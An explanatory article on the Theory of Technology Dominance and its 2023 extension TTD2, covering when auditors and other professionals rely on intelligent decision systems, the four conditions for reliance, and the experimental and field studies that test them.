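# The Theory of Technology Dominance and its extension TTD2: when knowledge workers rely too much on intelligent systems

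## What the theory explains and where it came from

The Theory of Technology Dominance (TTD) aims to explain when professionals will rely on software that gives expert advice, when that reliance improves or harms their decisions, and how long-term use affects their skills and their profession's knowledge. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton, two researchers in accounting and information systems, published it in 1998. In 2023, they and Matthew Holt published an extension called TTD2.

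Suppose an audit firm's software recommends treating a client's inventory controls as sound, and both a first-year auditor and a senior auditor with twenty years of practice receive this recommendation. According to the theory, the junior will probably follow it, because the junior has no other workable way to reach an answer. This is risky because the recommendation depends on facts that the junior gathered and entered, perhaps wrongly, and the junior does not know enough to notice when the result looks odd. The senior could do the task alone, and will consider the advice only if the task is hard, the software is familiar and its reasoning resembles an expert's. The theory predicts that the senior will make a better decision under those conditions. Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of intelligent decision aids on expert and novice decision‐makers' judgments*, tested experimentally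 whether a good match between user and software helps experts, and whether novices decide worse when the software is more expert than they are.

### The expert systems of the 1980s

The theory began as an attempt to explain why expert systems were a commercial disappointment. An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge, usually as a large set of "if... then..." rules, and applies it to facts the user supplies. In the 1980s the large accounting firms had high hopes for these programs. In 1985 a committee of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) asked how the profession could use them to provide services, improve performance and reduce costs.

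The AICPA's *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1987) was a response to that interest. The benefits it lists include preserving knowledge that a firm would otherwise lose when an expert retired or left. A firm could also send copies of that knowledge to offices that had no expert. Junior staff could handle work that would normally require more training or experience, which would free senior staff for more important tasks.

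Its main example is ExperTAX, a system that the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand built to help staff gather information for calculating and planning a client's taxes. Junior accountants had previously done this with questionnaires, often without seeing why a question mattered. The developers drew on the knowledge of more than thirty senior tax and audit professionals and encoded over three thousand rules, frames and facts. The program ran on an ordinary IBM personal computer. It chose its questions based on earlier answers and, on request, explained why it was asking them. Experienced managers and partners still made the decisions, using the program's report to prepare the final tax figures and advise the client.

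In its 1987 text, the AICPA subcommittee wrote that non-experts might become dependent on expert systems and never develop the skill of the original experts, a danger that Arnold and Sutton later built into a theory. The subcommittee thought this fear might prove exaggerated, as an earlier worry about computerized tax returns had. It was more certain that staff who had let a system make their decisions would be out of their depth when the system was not available. It also expected legal trouble for professionals who overruled a system that later turned out to be right, and thought this could make others reluctant to overrule one. Few firms had an expert system in daily use when the subcommittee made these forecasts.

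The boom in expert systems did not last. Gray, Chiu and colleagues (2014), in *The expert systems life cycle in AIS research*, cite a 1991 list of 43 expert systems in use or under development at the Big 6, then the six largest accounting firms. They conclude that any use of expert systems in the firms ended in the late 1990s. Sutton, Holt and Arnold (2016), in *The reports of my death are greatly exaggerated*, disagree with the wider conclusion that artificial intelligence had faded from accounting. They looked at artificial intelligence techniques in general, found only a lull in research in the late 1990s, and argued that the techniques remained in use as modules inside audit support systems, the software through which a firm organizes its audits. Both accounts can be right if the separate advisory programs disappeared while parts of their technology moved into everyday software. Auditors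 would find it much harder to avoid a module inside the software that runs the whole audit than to avoid a separate program.

In 1998, soon after the retreat from expert systems, Arnold and Sutton asked why the systems had achieved so little and how firms could use them better. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022) give these two questions as the theory's starting point in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, the working paper for TTD2. The theory suggests that the systems achieved little because experienced staff had little reason to consult a program that was unfamiliar or that approached a problem in a way they did not recognize, and the juniors who did follow such a program could make mistakes without noticing.

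There may also have been political reasons. *The socio-political constitution of expert systems and global knowledge expertise* (Dirsmith, Fischer and Samuel, 2005) reports a field study in the largest firms, which found that the firms meant to use software that encoded expertise to shift power from the partners who practised to those who administered. A practising partner who saw this would have had a motive to resist even a well-designed system. TTD does not account for such a motive because it explains reliance only by the person, the task and the software.

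### The basic terms

The theory defines an *intelligent system* as software that uses artificial intelligence techniques to give a knowledge worker advice or guidance. Older texts call it an "intelligent decision aid". Sutton and colleagues include expert systems, decision support systems, data analytics and algorithmic decision-making. They define the category by its function, making scarce expertise more widely available, rather than by technique. Generative AI therefore counts as an intelligent system when a professional uses it for expert advice, although a finding about a rule-based program of the 1990s may not hold for a chatbot.

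*Reliance* means taking the system's processes and outputs into account when making one's own decision, and it varies in degree. An auditor who slightly revises a conclusion after comparing the system's recommendation with the evidence relies on the system a little, while one who copies the recommendation into the file relies on it almost completely.

*Technology dominance* is the state in which the system, not its user, takes primary control of the decision. TheorizeIt, an online reference work on information systems theories, records this 1998 definition in its entry *Theory of Technology Dominance* (2011). In *How Much Automation Is Too Much?*, Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) describe the same state from the user's side, as taking a subservient position and deferring to the technology.

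Sutton and colleagues call reliance a "necessary precondition" of dominance, since a system has no control over a decision if the user ignores it. But a user can rely on a system without being dominated by it. The senior auditor in the example may study the recommendation, learn from it and still make the decision. The theory even predicts that reliance will improve decisions when user and system are equally expert. A study that measures only how often people accept a system's advice therefore does not measure dominance.

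*Over-reliance* is a narrower idea, which Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define in the common way as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating a task to the system when that is undesirable. It is a behavior, unlike trust, which is a state of mind. Their example is a programmer who accepts code with a security flaw from a language model despite knowing enough to act differently. The word is most useful when reserved for cases like this one, in which the advice is wrong and the user could have known or found out. The opposite failure, under-reliance, means ignoring good advice or not using a helpful system at all.

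Dominance and over-reliance often occur together, but they are different. A junior who defers entirely to a correct recommendation has given up control of the decision without making an error. The difference also affects evidence, because researchers can count cases of over-reliance only where there is a right answer to compare with. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this is difficult when people ask language models for ethical or creative judgements. The AICPA subcommittee noted in 1987 that many of the problems accountants solve also have no readily determinable right answer, and that a system's mistake could go undetected for some time.

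The theory's ideal is an *electronic colleague*, a system that would work with an expert as another human expert would. Arnold and Sutton imagined the two sharing information and recommendations and passing control of the process back and forth, with the human always keeping some control. They drew on earlier research in which pairs of people made better decisions than individuals. The idea assumes a user with enough knowledge to contribute, which a novice does not yet have.

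### Relying on a system and adopting it

A better-known body of research is about why people adopt technology. Davis (1989) set out the technology acceptance model in *Perceived usefulness, perceived ease of use, and user acceptance of information technology*. In this model, people accept a system when they expect it to be useful and easy to use. The model is meant to apply to many kinds of software and users.

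*The Role of Complexity within Intelligent Decision Aids on User Reliance* (Williams, 2020) distinguishes adopting a system from relying on it, which comes later. One of its examples is the spell-checker in a word processor. A writer who keeps it switched on has adopted it. Reliance begins when the program marks a word and the writer must decide whether to take the correction or ignore it. A person can use the same program all day and rely on it for only some decisions.

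Williams treats TTD as an extension of the acceptance model. Sutton and colleagues instead describe it as a specialized theory of judgement, quite different from general theories of acceptance and use. Their view suits current professional work better. When a firm requires its staff to use a system, they do not choose whether to adopt it, but they may still differ in how far they let it shape their decisions.

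### The eight propositions

Arnold and Sutton divided the theory into three phases: the conditions for reliance, the short-term effects on decisions, and the long-term effects on individual skill and on the profession. The table paraphrases the 1998 propositions, which both TheorizeIt and Sutton and colleagues reproduce, and shows how TTD2 changes them. Cognitive fit is a match between the system's way of solving a task and the way the decision-maker normally solves it. TTD2 replaces cognitive fit with cognitive congruence, a match between the system's way and the way the user believes an expert would solve the task. Deskilling is the loss of an existing skill, or the failure to develop one that the work used to teach.

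| Phase | No. | Proposition of 1998 | In TTD2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 1 | Among users with low to moderate experience, more experience goes with less reliance. | Same content |
| Reliance | 2 | Greater task complexity goes with more reliance. | Applies only to users with moderate to high experience |
| Reliance | 3 | When experience and perceived complexity are high, greater familiarity with the system goes with more reliance. | Includes users with moderate experience |
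| Reliance | 4 | When experience and perceived complexity are high, closer cognitive fit goes with more reliance. | Congruence replaces fit; familiarity must also be high; includes users with moderate expertise |
| Short-term effects | 5 | When user and system differ in expertise, a less expert user runs a greater risk of a poor decision. | Same, with additions on how novices go wrong |
| Short-term effects | 6 | When user and system match in expertise, more reliance goes with better decisions. | Same, with additions on how systems can keep experts involved |
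| Long-term effects | 7 | Continued use of a system goes with deskilling in the field of its use. | Same, with additions on design and lack of practice |
| Long-term effects | 8 | Broad, long-term use of systems in a field goes with slower growth of the field's knowledge. | Same, with additions on professional debate and innovation |

Each proposition gives the direction of a relationship but not its size. A firm cannot use proposition 7 to predict how many years of using a system it takes for staff to lose a skill, or how much of the skill they will lose. Some propositions are also easier to test than others. For propositions 5 and 6, an experimenter can give novices and experts the same system and compare their decisions in one afternoon. But it takes years to observe a skilled person losing a skill, and it is not obvious how to measure the growth of a profession's knowledge.

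### What TTD2 adds

By 2018 researchers had tested the reliance propositions repeatedly, and several studies had found worse decisions and weaker skills among users of intelligent systems. In a paper that year, Sutton and colleagues wrote that nobody could explain well how dominance takes hold, or why users fail to gain expertise from the kind of experience earlier experts had. Without such an explanation, designers have little basis for preventing the harm. Some proposed remedies, such as slowing the software down so that users think longer, were also unacceptable to firms that depend on efficient work. Sutton and colleagues developed TTD2 to explain these causes. They reviewed every work that cited the 1998 paper, along with related research in psychology, neuroscience, medicine and human factors, the study of how people operate machines. They kept the eight propositions, made small changes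 to the reliance phase, and added sub-propositions about the user's attention and knowledge, the design of the system and the organization of work. The final version, *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2023), appeared in the *International Journal of Accounting Information Systems*. It draws on existing studies and reports no new experiment, so the added mechanisms still need to be tested.

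### Which workers and systems the theory covers

The theory is about the professions: auditing, tax advice, insolvency work, consulting, engineering, law and medicine. Sutton and colleagues say they focus on professions because these help their members develop expertise, and because professional firms can pay for advanced systems and keep competitors out. Researchers have since applied the theory to other people, including marketing managers and taxpayers who use tax software, but its claims about long-term harm make most sense where people normally spend years becoming experts. Someone who asks a chatbot for relationship advice may well rely on it too much, but has no professional skill to lose and no employer who supplied the system.

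TTD also assumes that the professional works with a system provided by the firm. By contrast, psychologists who study "algorithm aversion" and "algorithm appreciation" often test whether people prefer advice from an algorithm or from a human. Sutton and colleagues place that choice outside the theory because in a professional firm the system usually replaces the human adviser. Staff may have to justify not using it, so the senior auditor in the opening example probably has to work with the software, even when free to disagree with it.

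## The four conditions for reliance

Two auditors who must both use their firm's software may still let it influence their conclusions to very different degrees. TTD explains the difference by four factors, which Sutton and colleagues write as a function:

*reliance = f (task expertise, task complexity, familiarity, cognitive congruence)*

The *f* means only that reliance depends on the four factors. Sutton and colleagues give no units or weights for the factors and no rule for combining them.

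### What each factor means

*Task expertise* is how far a person has progressed from novice to expert at a given decision task, including how far they have formed strategies for it. Because expertise is specific to the task, a senior auditor who knows manufacturers' inventories thoroughly may be close to a novice when first asked to audit carbon credits.

An auditor who has tested inventory controls every winter for ten years by filling in the same checklist may not know how to proceed in a warehouse that the checklist does not fit. This auditor has plenty of experience but little expertise as defined here, so the theory predicts the same heavy reliance as for a first-year auditor.

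Such cases may be common. *How Experience and Expertise Affect the Use of a Complex Technology*, a survey of 187 people who used data warehouses (large stores of business data), found a correlation of only 0.35 between experience and expertise, so differences in experience account for about 12% of the differences in expertise. The survey was about skill with a technology, not professional judgement, but researchers testing TTD face the same problem when they use seniority to measure expertise. Williams, for example, ranked users by job title, from analyst to executive. The theory's wording also blurs the distinction. The 1998 version called this factor "task experience". TTD2 uses "expertise" in the function and in proposition 4 but keeps "experience" in propositions 1 to 3.

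*Task complexity* is how much a task demands of the cognitive abilities of the person doing it. Psychologists often call this task difficulty, according to TheorizeIt. Calculating the deferred tax of a foreign subsidiary may overwhelm a general auditor but take a tax specialist ten minutes, so counting the steps is not enough to determine a task's complexity. A task becomes less complex for a person who learns to do it, so the only tasks that are complex for an expert are those that are hard even for experts.

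People can misjudge complexity too, and Propositions 3 and 4 refer to *perceived* complexity. Suppose a client's warehouse looks ordinary, but a third of the goods in it belong to another company. A senior auditor who thinks the job is routine sees no reason to consult the software, although its advice might be especially useful.

*Familiarity* is how comfortable a user is with a system because of earlier use or training with it or a similar one. A user can be comfortable with a system without understanding it. If a firm replaces the rules behind its software's recommendations with a statistical model but leaves the screens unchanged, an auditor who has used the software for three years will probably feel as comfortable as before. The auditor would then still count as familiar with the system, despite knowing nothing about how it now reaches its recommendations.

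*Decoding Algorithm Appreciation* (Mahmud et al.) distinguished several kinds of familiarity in an experiment with 327 people who made predictions with or without an algorithm's advice. Trust in algorithms was related to familiarity with algorithms, but not significantly to familiarity with the task. Knowing how well the algorithm performed changed the first relationship. TTD's definition of familiarity does not mention knowledge of a system's track record, though a careful professional would surely want it.

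Unfamiliarity with a tool can also prevent experts from using what they know. Williams describes a 1992 experiment by Mackay, Barr and Kletke with 18 people. Some knew the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 well but had little experience of the task, while others knew the task well but had little experience of the program. Participants' comments suggested that people who struggled with the program could not fully apply their expertise, but the small sample makes this weak evidence.

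*Cognitive congruence* is the match between how the system works and how the user believes an expert would work, even if the user normally works differently. For example, a senior auditor might usually look for unsaleable stock by walking around the warehouse, but believe a specialist would calculate how quickly each product sells. Software that makes this calculation is congruent for this auditor. It would have had poor cognitive fit under the 1998 definition, because the auditor does not normally work that way.

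### Why novices and experts rely for different reasons

Sutton and colleagues wrote in a 2018 paper that the other three factors are irrelevant for a user with little experience, because relying on the system is the only feasible way for that user to solve the problem. For example, a first-year auditor does not yet know how experts reason, so they cannot reject software for reasoning differently.

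An expert can do the task alone, so the system has to be worth the effort of using it. Williams explains that experienced users benefit from a system only if it reduces the mental work of reaching a decision. A complex task takes more effort to do alone. Familiarity makes the software easier to operate, and congruence makes its recommendation easier to follow and check. The table applies this reasoning to one novice and to a senior auditor in four situations.

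| Auditor | Task complexity | Familiarity | Cognitive congruence | Predicted reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year auditor | Any | Any | Any | High, because the auditor has no other workable way to reach an answer |
| Senior auditor with a routine client | Low | High | High | Low, because working alone is quicker |
| Senior auditor in the first week with new software | High | Low | Not yet known | Low, because learning the software takes effort and its reasoning is still unclear |
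| Senior auditor with well-known software that reasons unlike any expert | High | High | Low | Low, because the auditor sees no good reason for the recommendation |
| Senior auditor with well-known software that reasons like an expert | High | High | High | High, because the software makes a hard task easier |

"High" covers different behaviors in the first and last rows. The first-year auditor will probably copy the recommendation into the file, while the senior will weigh it against the evidence. Both count as reliance because the definition requires only that they use the system's output in their decision.

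The table leaves out people between these extremes. An auditor with four years of practice can handle ordinary clients alone and so relies on the software less than in the first year, but also begins to notice whether it is worth consulting on a difficult client. Propositions 1 to 4 of TTD2 all apply to this auditor, because the first covers users of low to moderate experience and the other three cover users of moderate to high experience. Reliance should therefore fall as a novice learns, and later rise again for hard tasks if the system is suitable.

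This assumes that novices learn. Sutton and colleagues warned in 2018 that if people who work with intelligent systems never develop expertise, all users will eventually be novices. Complexity, familiarity and congruence would then no longer affect whether they rely on the system.

### How TTD2 changed the four propositions

TTD2 keeps the content of proposition 1 and changes the other three. Proposition 2, on complexity, originally applied to every user. This conflicted with the theory's claim that novices rely on the system regardless of complexity. TTD2 removes the conflict by restricting the proposition to users with moderate to high experience.

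Extending propositions 3 and 4 to people with moderate experience fits the available evidence, since Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that most TTD studies used experienced participants who were not really experts.

TTD2 also adds a condition to proposition 4: congruence increases reliance only when the user is already familiar with the system. This is probably because people cannot judge how a system reasons until they have worked with it. Sutton and colleagues similarly point out that an expert cannot know the congruence of an algorithm that allows no interaction. Some support comes from online shopping research by Komiak and Benbasat, cited in *The Role of Design Characteristics in Shaping Perceptions of Similarity* (Al-Natour, Benbasat and Cenfetelli, 2006). Customers who knew how a recommendation program worked could assess how well it took account of their needs.

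Sutton and colleagues describe the changes as mainly a matter of terminology, but two of them also make the theory harder to refute. A finding that complexity made no difference to novices would contradict proposition 2 of the 1998 theory but agree with TTD2. A finding that congruence had no effect on experts using a system for the first time would count against the old proposition 4 but not the new one. TTD2 is, however, more consistent than the 1998 theory.

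### From cognitive fit to cognitive congruence

The standard for judging the system's reasoning has changed more than once. In TheorizeIt's record of the 1998 definition, cognitive fit compares the system's processes with those the user normally applies. Sutton and colleagues quote it with "[expert]" inserted before "decision-maker", which makes an expert's practice the standard. Their own definition of congruence instead uses what the user believes an expert does.

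They changed the name because "cognitive fit" already had an established meaning. Iris Vessey introduced the term in a 1991 theory, which grew out of the finding that people solved similar problems differently depending on whether they saw the data in tables or graphs. Williams describes Vessey's fit as a match between how a problem is presented and the task of solving it. For example, a graph suits a question about a trend, while a table suits a question about an exact figure. Sutton and colleagues interpret Vessey more strictly, writing that fit requires the system to contain the optimal decision model. On either interpretation, a user can misjudge the fit. An auditor may feel comfortable with a program's reasoning even though another method would give better results.

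According to Sutton and colleagues, the 1998 definition assumed that an expert would know which strategy leads to a successful decision. Merely experienced users may not know this, so asking them about fit reveals only whether the system matches their idea of good practice. Al-Natour, Benbasat and Cenfetelli avoided this problem in a 2008 study by measuring how similar users *thought* the system's decision process and decisions were to their own. TTD2 adopts this idea as congruence, a match between the user's schema, or mental model of the task, and a schema shared by a group. In an audit firm, the software would embody the group's schema. TTD2's definition differs slightly from the 2008 measure, because its standard is an imagined expert's approach rather than the user's own preferred one. These approaches are much the same for a real expert but can differ for the moderately experienced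 users whom TTD2 now includes.

Al-Natour and colleagues explain the appeal of similar systems with the similarity-attraction hypothesis from social psychology. People like others who resemble them, partly because agreement confirms their views and reduces conflict, and they respond to interactive software in much the same way. In the researchers' experiment with an automated shopping assistant, reported in *The Role of Similarity in e-Commerce Interactions* (2005), the actual similarity between user and assistant predicted how similar to themselves users thought the assistant was. In *The Adoption of Online Shopping Assistants*, the same three researchers found that perceived similarity affected users' evaluations more than did their separate assessments of their own decision process and the assistant's. This supports TTD2's treatment of congruence as a relation between user and system.

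Users can also like a system's reasons and reject its conclusion. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. Each person saw replies from three AI advisers. One matched only the decision that the person's values favored, one argued from those values but recommended the opposite decision, and one matched both the values and the decision. When asked which adviser they would consult, participants chose the one that matched only their values 40% of the time, about ten percentage points more often than the one that matched only their decision and about eight points more often than the one that matched both. The preference weakened when they considered giving the advisers new tasks.

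The result supports measuring a system's reasoning separately from its answers, as TTD2's definition implies. It does not show that congruent reasoning makes people follow advice, because participants chose whom to ask and did not have to act on the reply. The dilemmas also had no right answer, unlike many questions in an audit.

### Congruent systems can be wrong

Congruence does not guarantee accuracy, because it depends on what the user believes. Suppose a senior auditor and the firm's software both treat a client's clean record over five years as strong evidence that its inventory controls work, but this year a new warehouse manager has begun to falsify the counts. The software is wrong, and its agreement makes the senior more confident in the mistake. Another program correctly flags the client because deliveries cluster in the last hour before each count, but the senior has never heard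 of an expert using this sign and dismisses the warning. If the task is complex and both programs are familiar, proposition 4 predicts more reliance on the program that is wrong.

Congruence is a better guide in shopping than in auditing, because the best product for a customer depends on that customer's preferences, while the value of a client's inventory doesn't depend on the auditor's. Al-Natour and colleagues cite a study by Aksoy and Bloom in which consumers made better decisions, with less searching, when a program weighted product features the way they did.

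Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Critical or Compliant?* that people often miss faulty reasoning. They showed each of 800 online workers one AI judgement about a moral situation, with a written explanation. They had removed an important step from some explanations and added a contradiction or an invented detail to others. Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. Some of these reports may have been guesses, since 15.5% of people who saw a sound explanation also reported an error. Trust in the system correlated strongly with agreement with its judgement (0.82), and people who agreed more were somewhat less likely to report an error.

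These correlations do not show whether agreement made people less careful or noticing an error made them disagree. The low detection rate for missing steps is still worrying under TTD2, because a congruent system is likely to leave out the same steps as its user. But the participants were not professionals judging cases in their own field, and an expert might notice more.

Agreement also makes people happier with a system. In *Satisfaction in human-DSS interaction is interactively modulated by broad DSS representations* (Musicò, Fraboni and colleagues, 2026), 101 people made everyday choices, such as which shoes to wear for sightseeing, together with simulated decision systems. On a scale from 0 to 100, their satisfaction was about 43 points higher after a good outcome than after a bad one, and about 21 points higher when the system had agreed with them than when it had disagreed. Some of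 the effect of agreement may come from annoyance at being overruled, because the system's choice was carried out in every disagreement the researchers analyzed.

Proposition 4 can therefore describe behavior correctly without being good advice for designers. A firm that makes its software more congruent may persuade its experts to use it more, but it still has to check whether the software's answers are correct.

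### Do experts need all the conditions at once?

The theory is ambiguous about how the conditions combine. In their 2018 paper, Sutton and colleagues wrote that experienced users need all three other conditions before a system is worth the effort. The TTD2 paper also calls the conditions necessary for experts, but adds that, with repeated use, an experienced person "may balance" the complexity of a decision against familiarity and comfort with the system's congruence. If people balance the conditions, a strong one can make up for a weak one.

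Some invented scores show why this matters. Suppose a senior auditor's situation scores 0.9 for complexity, 0.9 for familiarity and 0.1 for congruence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the auditor relies on the software if the combined score is above 0.5. If the conditions trade off equally, the combined score is their average:

(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.63

If the conditions trade off, the average score predicts that the auditor will rely on the system. If all the conditions are necessary, the lowest score sets the limit, so the combined score is 0.1 and the auditor should not rely on it. For a second senior who scores 0.6 on all three, the average and the minimum are both 0.6, so both rules predict reliance. An experiment could compare groups of auditors like these two. The first group should rely on the system slightly more than the second if the conditions trade off, and much less if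 all are necessary.

Readers also often mistake the theory's diagram for a process in which a user checks one condition after another. Sutton and colleagues reject this reading, but the mistake is understandable because their proposition 4 applies only to users with at least moderate expertise, and only when perceived complexity and familiarity are already high. Even if users consider all the conditions together, it remains unclear whether they average them or require each one to be met.

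The explanation based on effort supports a trade-off, because an expert with a hard enough task may find it worthwhile to work out what an unfamiliar program is doing. So does Proposition 3, which does not mention congruence and so implies that greater familiarity increases reliance even on a system whose reasoning differs from the expert's. But professionals have to defend their conclusions, and an auditor who cannot follow the software's reasoning may refuse its advice no matter how well they know the program. The two passages in the TTD2 paper are compatible if experts require all the conditions before they start relying on a system and trade them off only after repeated use. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by following experts from their first week with a new system.

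Social scientists study this kind of problem in configurational theory. Two of its central ideas are that a condition may have its effect only in combination with others, and that different combinations may lead to the same outcome (Newcastle University, *Configurational Theory*). TTD clearly involves the second idea, because novices and experts come to rely on systems by different routes. Whether it involves the first depends on how the ambiguity is resolved. Misangyi et al. argue in *Embracing Causal Complexity* that conventional correlation-based methods are not designed for such patterns. A simple regression, for example, estimates a separate effect for each factor and adds them together. It could show that familiarity and congruence both matter without showing whether an expert needs both.

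The answer would also affect what firms spend money on. If strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another, a firm could train senior staff to use software despite its unusual reasoning. If all the conditions are necessary, training would achieve little until the developers changed the reasoning or explained it in terms experts recognize.

### What reliance means when use is compulsory

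Sutton and colleagues note that firms add to the pressure to rely on a system when they make it compulsory. A firm can require an auditor to open the program, fill in every field and record its recommendation, but it cannot as easily control how much the recommendation influences the auditor's judgement.

A senior auditor might decide that the inventory controls are weak and only then complete the required screens. The file would show full use of the system, but the auditor would not have relied on it, because its output played no part in the decision. Another senior might doubt the software's recommendation but accept it to avoid writing a justification for rejecting it. This counts as reliance because the output determined the decision, even if the task was simple and the software's reasoning seemed wrong. None of the four factors explains the second senior's behavior. The cost explanation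 could do so if it counted the effort of justifying a refusal, but the reliance function has no term for that effort.

Compulsory use also makes reliance hard to measure. Williams, who studied credit ratings at a financial firm, counted users as relying on the system if they left its recommended rating unchanged. Suppose a banker plans to give a client a rating of 12, the system recommends 8, and the banker settles on 9. The firm's records would show a rejection, although the system moved the banker most of the way to its recommendation. A colleague who had independently arrived at 8 would appear to rely completely on the system. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to record each person's judgement before they see the recommendation.

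## What tests of the four conditions found

Researchers have tested TTD's predictions of harm more often than its conditions for reliance. Of the six tests of the theory that TheorizeIt listed in 2011, three were about the quality of novices' and experts' decisions, one was about deskilling, and two were about reliance. Hampton (2005) tested the first four propositions together in *Determinants of reliance*. Hunton, Arnold and Reck (2010) tested proposition 2, which predicts more reliance when a task is complex, in *Decision Aid Reliance*.

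*Decision Aid Reliance*, by Hunton and colleagues, no longer counts as evidence because *Contemporary Accounting Research* retracted it in 2015. It had seemed valuable because it followed professionals at their normal work. It used a year of earnings forecasts from analysts at a large mutual fund company, who predicted the next four quarters at the end of each quarter. Reviews of the theory from before 2015 may still include the study.

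### Why Hampton could not test familiarity

Sutton and colleagues call Hampton's study the only experiment to test all four propositions at once. They think others have not tried because the design is complex and needs many participants. Setting each of the four factors at just two levels, high and low, gives 16 combinations. With 20 people for each combination, the experiment needs 320 participants, half of them experienced. A study of physicians led by Goddard tested at least three of the propositions. According to Sutton and colleagues, both studies strongly supported the theory except on familiarity.

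Accounts differ on what went wrong with familiarity in Hampton's experiment. Sutton and colleagues write that all participants rated their familiarity with the system as high, which left no differences to analyze. Williams writes that Hampton did observe some differences between groups, but that they were not statistically significant and that Hampton thought the design might be to blame. On either account, the result is not good evidence that familiarity has no effect. When researchers estimate the effect of familiarity on reliance, the uncertainty of the estimate (its standard error) is roughly

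*standard error ≈ s / (d × √n)*

Here *s* is the variation in reliance that familiarity does not explain, *d* is the spread of the familiarity ratings, and *n* is the number of participants. Suppose *d* would be 1.5 points in a mixed group but is only 0.5 because nearly all the participants feel comfortable with the program. The standard error is then three times as large, and the experimenter would need nine times as many participants to bring it back down to the mixed group's level.

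Familiarity is hard to test in an experiment. Experimenters usually have to show people how to use a program before they can test anything else, so few participants remain unfamiliar with it. A better questionnaire would probably not have helped, because Hampton already asked how comfortable people were with the program, which is close to the theory's definition of familiarity. Researchers could get a better test at a firm that introduces new software by comparing the same staff in their first week and after six months.

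### Novices, professionals and difficult tasks

Proposition 1 predicts that people with little experience rely on a system more than people with moderate experience do. In an experiment that Jensen, Lowry, Burgoon and Nunamaker published in 2010, students and law enforcement officers watched recorded interviews and judged whether the speakers were lying, with help from a program that gave its own assessment. The students relied on the program more than the officers did, as the theory predicts, and both groups judged more accurately with its help.

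Other results did not fit the theory. The officers did not benefit more from the program than the students, although TTD predicts that a sophisticated system is most useful to an experienced person. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how they interacted with the program. Both often discounted its advice when it contradicted their own judgment.

That the students did this is especially surprising because the theory assumes that novices have no workable alternative. But everybody has some practice at judging whether other people are lying, so a student who disagrees with the program has an opinion to fall back on, unlike a first-year auditor who has never assessed inventory controls. The officers may also have been less expert than their occupation suggests. If they were not much better than the students at detecting lies without help, the experiment did not compare novices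 with experts as the theory defines them.

The officers often did not look at the program's explanation when its advice conflicted with their judgment. Sutton and colleagues find this surprising, because the explanations could have made the officers more familiar with the program's strategy and helped them see whether it fitted their own. Williams's literature review cites the same experiment as evidence that explanations increase reliance even among experienced users, but that is hard to reconcile with how often the officers left them unread. An explanation can increase cognitive congruence only if the user reads it, and these officers had the most reason to read one when they were inclined to dismiss the advice.

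Parkes (2017), in *The effect of individual and task characteristics on decision aid reliance*, studied a task closer to the theory's original subject. In a laboratory, 65 novices and 65 experienced practitioners used a program called Insolve-DG to help decide two insolvency cases, one more complex than the other. Parkes distinguished a case's complexity, which is the same for everyone, from the difficulty each person had with it. Expertise and complexity affected reliance only through difficulty. The more complex case was harder for people, expertise made the cases easier, and difficulty affected how much people relied on the program.

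This result supports the theory's definition of complexity as the demands a task makes on a particular person. It also suggests that propositions 1 and 2 may describe the same cause. A novice and an expert with an unusually hard case would both rely on the system because they find the task difficult. TTD2 distinguishes the two, since under it complexity matters only for users with at least moderate experience. If difficulty alone explains reliance, novices should rely less on the system when a case is easy even for them. Researchers could test this by giving novices a few cases they can solve alone.

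These experiments are hard to combine because "experience" means something different in almost every one, so a person could count as experienced in one study and as a novice in another. Hampton counted the evaluations a participant had been exposed to. Jensen and colleagues compared occupations. Williams also mentions a study by Mascha and Smedley that tested how well participants knew some required reading.

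### Accepting and rejecting credit ratings

Williams tested the theory on decisions people had made at work. The records came from a large American financial firm and covered 6 June to 30 August 2019. The firm's software estimates how likely a client is to default within twelve months and converts the estimate into a rating on a 27-point scale. It chooses one of many statistical models based on the transaction's features, such as its size and industry. The user can accept the rating or start a process to override it.

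The records contained 129,614 ratings. Williams excluded 100,619 of them because the system had produced them automatically, without a user's decision, or because a user had scored the client manually. Williams then randomly chose 250 of the more than 1,300 users. They had made 4,940 decisions and rejected the software's rating in 512 of them, or 10.4%.

| Factor | How Williams measured it | Effect on acceptance (coefficient) | What the theory predicts |
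|---|---|---|---|
| Task experience | Job rank, from 1 to 5 | Higher rank, more acceptance (0.369) | Less reliance as experience grows from low to moderate |
| Task complexity | Not measured | None available | More reliance |
| Familiarity | Number of times the person used the software in the period | Not significant (0.006) | More reliance, for experienced users with complex tasks |
| Cognitive fit | Number of days on which the person used the same model | Not significant (0.006) | More reliance, for experienced users with complex tasks |
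| Complexity of the model | Number of variables, factors and interactions | More complex model, less acceptance (−0.036) | No prediction |

The coefficients come from a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds that a user accepts a rating. A coefficient of 0.369 multiplies the odds by e^0.369, or about 1.45, for each step up in rank. If a junior accepts 90% of ratings, the odds are 9 to 1. One rank higher, they would be about 13 to 1, an acceptance rate of 93%. Williams's estimate of the average effect is smaller, about 0.9 of a percentage point per rank for a model of average complexity. The effect is modest but in the opposite direction to proposition 1.

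The results for familiarity and fit are much less informative. The two measures are so highly correlated (0.918) that the regression can hardly separate their effects. The correlation alone makes each standard error about two and a half times as large as it would be if the measures were unrelated. The highest value for fit is 165 days, but the records cover only 86 days, so the measure may really be a count of how often a person used a model. That would explain why it is so similar to the measure of familiarity. In any case, frequent use of a model doesn't show that a person finds its reasoning similar to their own. Williams was also hesitant about this measure and would not have claimed a significant result as theoretically relevant.

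The finding on complex models depends on how the data are analyzed. Williams's main analysis gives each combination of user and model its own baseline rate of acceptance. An analysis in the appendix instead gives separate baselines to each user and each of the 27 models. In that version, model complexity has no significant effect, while cognitive fit has a clearly significant positive effect. The evidence on complexity is weak even in the main analysis. Williams reports a one-sided p-value of 0.041 for its average effect, and the usual two-sided value would be about 0.08.

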